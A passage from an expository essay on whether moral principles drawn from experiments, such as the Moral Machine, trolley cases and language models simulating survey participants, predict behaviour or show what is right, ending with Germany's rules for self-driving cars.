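Participants gave up nothing by making these choices. *What we say and what we do* tested a dilemma in which people could earn money by letting someone else receive electric shocks, so sparing that person meant giving up money. In one of its experiments, 20 people made the choice for real and 26 imagined it. The researchers told participants that the study was about economic decisions, to avoid prompting them to think about morality, and excluded four who seriously doubted that the situation was real. According to Colman and colleagues, people said they would give up more money to spare the other person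 than they actually gave up when the shocks were real.

Colman and colleagues suggest that calm people misjudge the effect strong feelings will have on them, and that this could also explain the mouse experiment. People might underestimate both how much they will want real money and how strongly they will feel the urge to help five frightened animals. But because this explanation fits a change in either direction, it is hard to test until someone specifies in advance which feeling will be stronger. For now, the safest conclusion is that hypothetical answers probably overstate how much people will pay to avoid hurting others.

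Choices made in a laboratory, even with real money, may not match what people do elsewhere. In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that behaviour in games such as the dictator game depends on moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. All of these can differ outside the laboratory. A student dividing ten dollars while an experimenter watches may give away more than the same student would when passing a collection box.

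In 2019 Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several such games with their responses to real requests for help or donations, and with what they said they had done in the past. Choices in the games explained both kinds of behaviour poorly. Although the games failed to predict what individuals would do, they could still be accurate about average behaviour, or about the effect of changing one condition, such as the price of giving.

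Defenders of laboratory work, including the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman, reply that control is what allows researchers to identify causes, and that results from one field setting may not hold in another either. There is also a statistical defence. A single donation is a poor measure of generosity, since it depends on mood, spare change and whether the person is in a hurry. If two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the traits they measure:

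observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the true correlation between generosity in games and generosity in daily life is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the games and 0.3 for a single donation, the observed correlation would be only 0.5 × √0.21, or about 0.23. Researchers can reduce this problem by combining observations of several acts of generosity. If the correlation stays low even then, the critics are right that the two settings bring out different behaviour.

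### Accidents with known deaths

The Moral Machine had many more participants than any of these experiments, but its accidents are very different from ordinary driving. Unlike the website's visitors, a real driver usually faces uncertain risks and can often brake. In 2021 Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued that such dilemmas are of limited use to engineers and regulators, and proposed testing whether automated cars show common sense in more realistic driving situations.

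In an invented example of a more ordinary moral choice in traffic, a car overtaking a cyclist can leave either a narrow or a wide gap.

| | Cyclist's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Expected deaths in a billion overtakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 400 |
| Wide gap | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 300 |

The wide gap saves lives overall but doubles the passenger's risk. Designers therefore still have to decide how to divide risk between people inside and outside the car, which is a reason to ask the public. But the Moral Machine's weights apply to this decision only if people treat a tiny risk to many as equivalent to certain death for a few, and they may not. Someone who would never choose which of two people dies might accept a rule that shifts small risks between people, especially if everyone is sometimes a cyclist and sometimes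 a passenger.

Researchers can also make dilemmas more realistic by using events that actually happened. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* presents historical dilemmas, including whether to torture a confessed kidnapper to find a missing boy and whether survivors of an accident should eat their dead teammates. Using real events avoids doubts about whether, for example, a man's body can stop a train. However, some participants may know how the story ended, and they are still only imagining the decision.

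### Language models as participants

Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants with language models, partly to save time and money. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between the moral ratings of people and GPT-3.5 across 464 scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios to alter its meaning. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical the actions were, from −4 to +4. Each person saw either the original or the reworded versions.

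| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, but this training made little difference here. People gave an average rating of 2.6 to someone campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated the two cases almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81. It also strongly condemned closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito.

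The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios show little more than that a model can tell good actions from bad ones. People rated 16 of the actions as clearly good and the other 14 as clearly bad. Giving every good action the same score and every bad action a lower one would produce a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages.

A minimal pair depends on the sensitivity that these models lacked, since a participant who reacts mainly to the overall wording would treat Ned and Oscar alike. The models' repeated answers also varied far less than people's. In the case of the rightfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation was 2.93 among people and 0.07 across ten answers from GPT-4o-mini, so a researcher who relied on the model would not learn that people disagreed.

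All four models are now old, and newer ones may well account for the mosquito. But a model that understands a scenario may still not answer as people would. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that training language models to be helpful assistants makes them worse at mimicking people, and that the effect grows with each generation of models.

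Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human answers for every new use. A researcher who has collected human answers hardly needs simulated ones, so this check removes much of the saving. Models could still help earlier, for example by finding ambiguous wording before anyone pays participants. Even a model that matched survey answers perfectly would reproduce the gap between what people say they would do and what they do.

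## Whether extracted principles say anything about what is right

A principle could predict new choices, stay stable from week to week, carry over to real decisions, and still be a bad principle. Many societies have treated women as subordinate to men, and a choice model fitted to their members' decisions would have given that preference a large and reliable weight. Anyone who thinks an extracted principle is also evidence about right and wrong therefore needs a further argument. A modest version, with K standing for the principle, has three premises and a conclusion:

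1. People's choices fit K.
2. K explains judgments that people made under good conditions.
3. Judgments made under good conditions are evidence about what is right.
4. So K has some support.

One candidate for K is the intention principle, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The first premise is then fairly safe as long as K carries modest weight and is not a prohibition, because ratings followed the principle in all six of Cushman and colleagues' pairs of scenarios.

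The second premise is harder to establish. If people judge Ned more harshly than Oscar only because they see Ned as more of a cause of the death, then K fits their judgments but doesn't explain them.

It is also unclear which conditions are good for making moral judgments. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) had people consider the trolley and footbridge cases together. These participants rejected the intention principle, and some adopted utilitarianism instead. Seeing both cases might help people correct a mistake, because they notice that the number of deaths is the same. Or it might draw so much attention to the numbers that people overlook a real difference between the cases.

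The problem also arises in medical cases, not just trolley cases. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people's views about which treatment is more ethical can reverse depending on how researchers ask. The results may therefore apply only to a specific task, such as rating one case at a time or choosing between two. A researcher who calls one of these tasks better is already taking a view about how people ought to judge.

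### From "is" to "ought"

The third premise has to link statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move from one to the other without explaining the step. "Most people would spare the younger person" does not entail "A car ought to spare the younger person". The conclusion follows if we add "A car ought to do what most people would do", but that premise is a moral claim, and a bad one, since it would also justify acting on any prejudice that most people share.

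Facts about people can help support a moral conclusion, but because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", someone has to state and defend a moral premise that connects the two. A useful premise would specify whose judgments count, under what conditions, and what would cancel their support for the conclusion.

*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, about the duty people feel to rescue identifiable patients, gives an unusually explicit argument that people's dispositions can be evidence of what is right. Suppose that most people are strongly disposed to act in a certain way out of concern about harm, and that they criticise anyone who doesn't act that way and anyone who fails to join in the criticism. Suppose also that they keep these dispositions when they have full information and time to reflect. According to the paper, this pattern is prima facie evidence that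 a valid moral principle influences them, and anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain how they made the mistake.

By this standard, there is little evidence for the intention principle. Hauser and colleagues asked whether Ned may throw the switch, but not whether respondents would criticise him for doing so, or criticise a friend of his who saw nothing wrong with it.

The standard may also be too easy to meet. In a society with a strict code of revenge, people who believe that revenge prevents worse violence may despise a man who doesn't avenge his brother and anyone who still drinks with him. Time to reflect might not change their minds. As *The independence of medical ethics* points out, surviving reflection does not make a judgment enlightened, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe.

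Researchers disagree about whether evidence of how people choose can support conclusions about what is right. In the interviews reported in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics*, one researcher said, "You can't justify moral principles by numbers or by practices." Another thought that data could help by showing that people's intuitions respond to the right kind of factors.

Probability theory makes it clearer what a bridge has to do. Let *r* be the probability that people would make a certain judgment if K were correct, and *s* the probability that they would make it if K were not. Then

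odds on K after learning of the judgment = odds before × (*r*/*s*)

Suppose someone thinks K is as likely to be correct as not, and that *r* is 80% and *s* is 40%. Learning that people do judge this way doubles the odds, which raises the chance that K is correct to 67%. But if some bias would lead people to the same judgment whether or not K was correct, *s* is also 80% and the chance stays at 50%. If everybody shares the bias, collecting forty million answers instead of forty does not help.

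Nobody can measure *r* and *s* directly, because there is no list of known moral answers to check human judges against. Any estimate of *s* therefore depends on moral views we already hold.

### Intuitions that respond to the wrong feature

A debunking argument tries to show that a bias of this kind explains an intuition. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene made the best-known one. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, breaks it into premises and criticises it.

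Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas such as the footbridge. They proposed that emotional processes compete with slower reasoning. On their account, emotional processes lead to characteristically deontological judgments, such as that pushing the man is wrong even if it saves more lives, while slower reasoning leads to characteristically consequentialist judgments, which favour the option with the better outcome.

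Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, strangling or pushing, so humans developed an immediate emotional response to such acts, which throwing a switch doesn't trigger. Singer concludes that it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed by a method that was possible a million years ago or by a more recent one.

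The main argument is that we should discount deontological intuitions but continue to trust consequentialist ones, because the emotions behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal, which is morally irrelevant.

Berker first sets aside three simpler arguments that are easy to confuse with this one:

- Emotions are unreliable. This needs a reason, because a long tradition in philosophy treats emotions as a way of discovering what matters.
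- Emotional responses are quick shortcuts, which often go wrong. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability goes wrong because they know the right answer. In ethics, the right answer is what people are arguing about.
- Evolution shaped deontological intuitions for a world that no longer exists. But evolution presumably shaped consequentialist intuitions too.

Berker then raises four worries about the main argument. One is that it isn't clear that deontological intuitions respond to personal harm. Greene's team had counted a harm as personal if someone creates a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a trolley heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then ram into a bystander and kill him. This harm is personal under the team's definition, yet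 Kamm thinks the push is permissible. Greene has conceded that the original definition doesn't work.

A more accurate description of what people respond to might also turn out to be morally relevant. For example, people may seem to condemn a killing because the killer was standing close to the victim, which sounds like a silly reason. If they are actually responding to the fact that he created a new threat to someone who was safe, their reason no longer sounds silly.

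It also doesn't follow that consequentialist intuitions deserve more trust. A deontologist can reply that those intuitions leave out something important, for instance that one person's gain doesn't compensate another person for a loss. The dispute about which intuitions to trust then becomes the old dispute about which moral theory is right.

Berker's most serious worry is that the brain scans contribute nothing. The argument would be just as plausible without mentioning emotions, because it depends entirely on two claims: that people respond to a certain feature, and that this feature is morally irrelevant. The second claim is a moral judgment, which brain scans cannot establish. Neuroscience could still hint at which features people respond to. For example, if a brain region that distinguishes intended from unintended acts in other contexts is active during a dilemma, researchers might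 test whether intention affects the verdict.

In a passage quoted in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Greene agrees that moral conclusions drawn from science always need a moral premise as well, and disputes only what this means for the role of science.

Berker is right that the moral conclusion depends on a prior judgment about which features are morally relevant. But we also need to know which features people respond to, and reflection alone is a poor way to find out. Cushman and colleagues used paired scenarios, without brain scans, to show that physical contact affects people's judgments. Berker and some of the participants agree that it makes no moral difference whether someone does harm with bare hands or from a distance, so the case for discounting the effect of contact is strong. That case doesn't extend to the intention principle, which also shifted ratings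 in pairs where contact stayed the same. Many philosophers think that using a person as a means is morally relevant, so anyone who wants to discount this principle would have to argue against them directly.

### Kahane's case for using the data

Singer and Greene use experiments to cast doubt on intuitions. Kahane, in *The Armchair and the Trolley*, argues that experiments matter even if our intuitions are reliable, because a philosopher who looks for the principle implicit in verdicts about cases is making an assumption about psychology that psychologists can test.

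What produced a verdict matters more when we trust the verdict, as the stories of Ned and Oscar show. Suppose a philosopher reliably judges that Ned acts worse than Oscar, and concludes that the intention principle is correct. If the philosopher is actually reacting to a doubt about whether a man's body can stop a train, the verdict may be sound, but it supports a different principle, such as "don't kill someone for an uncertain benefit".

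A philosopher could object that a verdict supports the principle that would best justify it, regardless of what caused the verdict. Rawls took roughly this view when he said that an explication need not be a theory of causes. But if the philosopher's verdict doesn't depend on whether Ned uses the man, it is weak evidence about the many other cases that a principle about using people would cover. Kahane's argument therefore makes the second premise of the argument for K more demanding. K must be what people respond to, not just a formula that matches their answers. Many fitted weights don't meet this requirement, since rival formulas match the answers about as well.

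### Reflective equilibrium with data

In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases to fit each other, treating the judgments as evidence but none of them as final. In the wide version, the person also considers background theories, including scientific ones, so a finding that physical contact with the victim affects people's verdicts can count against those verdicts.

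Singer thinks Greene's findings undermine the whole method. *Fresh Air?* explains that Singer objects to treating intuitions as data for testing principles. Berker mentions a reply by the philosopher Folke Tersman, who argues that even if some intuitions are unreliable, wide reflective equilibrium can take this into account. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) also rejects the view that intuitions about cases should have no weight, whether that view is based on disagreement, framing effects or debunking explanations.

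Rawls described the method mainly for one careful person. Awad and colleagues propose a version for researchers, called computational reflective equilibrium, as the core of computational ethics. It replaces a person's principles with formulas or computer code, and a person's intuitions with measured judgments from representative samples of experts and the public. The researchers then go through a cycle:

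1. Formalise. Write the candidate moral principles, and a model of how people actually judge, precisely enough for a computer to apply them.
2. Test. Apply them to many cases, including invented extremes, real cases and simulations.
3. Evaluate. Measure where the formula and the judgments disagree, and whether the formula harms some group.
4. Revise. Change the formula, or set aside the judgments, and start again.

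Awad and colleagues describe how this might work when a new disease causes a shortage of ventilators. Hospitals often have guidelines that leave room for discretion, so doctors may follow principles they aren't aware of. An algorithm trained on past decisions could reveal, for example, that doctors give weight to a factor that isn't in the guidelines. Ethicists and doctors, with input from the public, would then decide whether the factor belongs in the guidelines or is a bias to remove.

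The cycle is good at exposing conflicts, since a formula gives a definite answer in every case, but it is less helpful for resolving them. Awad and colleagues list several possible responses when experts and the public disagree. Public opinion might break a tie between moral theories. Policymakers might drop a well-justified policy because the public would reject it, or they might inform the public first, since most people don't know how painful and inconvenient kidney dialysis is. These responses can lead to opposite policies, and choosing between them is a moral decision. Researchers who judge a formula mainly by how accurately it predicts people's answers have already decided that the formula should usually give way to those answers.

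### Which public preferences to filter out

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reject the view that self-driving cars should follow whatever the public prefers, because people would probably also prefer to save members of their own ethnic group, and no amount of support would justify such a rule. But they also reject ignoring the public, because moral theories conflict, philosophers have their own biases, and in a democracy public support is a reason in favour of a policy.

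Their procedure begins with survey data, which they screen, or "launder". Researchers should discard preferences that depend on a passing mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant changes in wording. Participants have to understand the question and have time to think, and the sample has to represent the population. Researchers should also check whether people act as they say they would. In one set of surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.

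Open-minded deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with moral theories and existing guidelines. Citizens' juries can contribute first, followed by policymakers with advice from ethicists, lawyers and scientists. A preference gains support with each reasonable theory that agrees with it. The deliberators dismiss a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. When the theories disagree, Savulescu and colleagues offer no fixed rule, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that capture the public's views. The result goes into the ordinary democratic process. Unlike Rawls's method, the procedure isn't meant to revise the theories.

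They illustrate it with four preferences about whom to save, the first three from the Moral Machine and the fourth from another study. They compare each preference with three moral theories. A strict Kantian view holds that everyone has equal dignity and nobody may be traded off against others. Utilitarianism favours the greatest total well-being. Contractualism asks what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be.

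| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | rejects | supports | supports | strong claim to shape policy |
| Young over old | rejects | supports | probably supports when the age gap is large | needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | rejects | rejects | rejects | filtered out |
| Non-disabled over disabled | rejects | depends on how disability affects well-being | perhaps supports for very severe disability | needs better evidence |

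Contractualism supports saving more lives because this lowers each person's risk of dying when nobody knows which position they will be in. If a car will kill either one person or a group of five, each of the six has a one in six chance of dying if the car spares the group, and a one in two chance if a coin toss decides. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 participants would save five people instead of tossing a coin between the five and one other person.

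The preference for non-disabled people shows that a popular view can be mistaken even when a theory seems to support it. Utilitarians would share this preference only if disability greatly reduced well-being. But most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and surveys find that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives. The preference may therefore rest on a factual mistake.

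Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine data pass the first screen reasonably well, partly because all nine preferences went in the same direction in every demographic group. But most of Bigman and Gray's participants treated young and old equally when they had that option. The preference for the young may be real, but it is hard to call it robust until researchers understand why offering that option changed the results so much.

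Checking preferences against behaviour can also mislead. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 76% of participants said that self-driving cars should save the most lives. But when they rated how willing they would be to buy each car, from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to a car that protects its passengers and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. If researchers corrected the first answer to match what people would buy, the procedure would start from a selfish preference. Savulescu and colleagues clearly don't want that, since they argue that the law should not leave this choice to the market. Behaviour is a better guide when people have misjudged what they value than when they fail to act on it.

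Counting theories has a weakness too, because the result depends on which theories are on the list and how different they are. Savulescu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't know which person they will be often choose as a utilitarian would. The agreement between utilitarianism and contractualism about age may therefore count for less than agreement between two independent views.

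Researchers are developing the procedure further. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums on whether healthcare should take account of patients' responsibility for their own illness, and argue that referendums often don't capture the reasons behind people's votes. According to a job announcement posted by Bauer (2026), Savulescu co-leads a national research programme in Singapore named after collective reflective equilibrium. The programme covers pandemics, artificial intelligence and other subjects.

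### Three uses of a principle

Much of the disagreement about extracted principles comes from people using them for different purposes, which call for different evidence.

| Purpose | What the principle must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how people think | identify what people respond to, and predict new cases that rival principles get wrong | be morally defensible |
| Provide evidence about what is right | explain judgments made under good conditions, and survive attempts to debunk them, given a defensible bridging premise | be popular as a policy |
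| Justify a policy people will accept | win support when people see the actual rule and its consequences, within the limits set by law and basic rights | describe how people make their own choices |

A principle can serve one of these purposes but not the others. The effect of physical contact helps explain people's judgments, but it is poor evidence about morality. Tossing a coin to choose between two similar kidney patients might be an acceptable policy even if nobody would decide that way for their own family.

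A principle can be widely accepted without being morally justified. Savulescu and colleagues want their procedure to provide both acceptance and justification, and acknowledge that the two can conflict. A policy based on theories that nobody outside philosophy believes would be less legitimate, while one based on popularity alone could include harmful views.

### The German rule against choosing by age

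The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out twenty rules for self-driving cars in Germany. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, in line with the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car may not choose between a child and an older person on such grounds because human dignity is inviolable.

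Researchers don't break this rule if they use the tendency to spare the young only to explain how people think. But the tendency doesn't show which principle visitors to the Moral Machine were following. They may have wanted to save the person with more years left, or the one who had lived fewer years, or they may have felt protective towards children. To tell these apart, an experimenter could ask people to choose between a 20-year-old with two years to live and a healthy 40-year-old.

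Why people favour the young matters morally, because each possible principle needs its own defence. If the number of years left counts, a car should also favour healthy people over ill people of the same age. Rule 9 forbids that too, and some supporters of the young might not accept it. A protective feeling towards children wouldn't justify sparing a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old. The survey results are therefore some evidence that age matters morally, but not enough to show that the commission was wrong.

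The commission treats age and numbers differently. It argues that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Before an accident, nobody knows who will be in the smaller group, so the rule is in everyone's interest. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

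An age rule fails this test, because a 70-year-old knows in advance that it will increase their risk. Its defenders could reply that everyone is young first, so the rule treats people alike over a whole lifetime. That is a good reply for people born after the rule takes effect, but not for those who are already 70, who would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit. Even a rule about numbers meets the commission's test only approximately, since someone who usually walks alone gains less from it than someone who usually travels in a group.

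The preference for the young is even weaker as grounds for a policy, because many people who would save a child when forced to choose might accept a law that ignores age. Researchers should test this by showing people the German rule, the reasons for it and its likely effects, and asking whether they could accept it. Even a clear majority against the rule might not be enough to change it, because lawmakers would also have to show that a rule based on age respects human dignity, which the German constitution protects.

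Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving kept Rule 9's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics but left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another (Kirchmair, 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*). The law also doesn't require cars to save the greater number. The commission had not agreed on this point. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, but thought it might be reasonable to minimise deaths when everyone involved was already in danger.

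Kirchmair warns against settling such questions by survey alone, partly because trolley cases became famous by showing that the number of lives at stake doesn't always decide the answer. But Kirchmair thinks it would be a mistake to ignore a strong and consistent preference, and criticises the law for leaving the matter open. The case for letting public opinion influence the rule is strongest here, because the preference for saving more lives is strong, utilitarianism and contractualism both support it, and the experts who disagreed could not settle the question themselves. Researchers could ask the public about the two situations the commission distinguished. In one, the car would have to turn towards someone who was safe, and in the other, everyone it might hit is already in its path.
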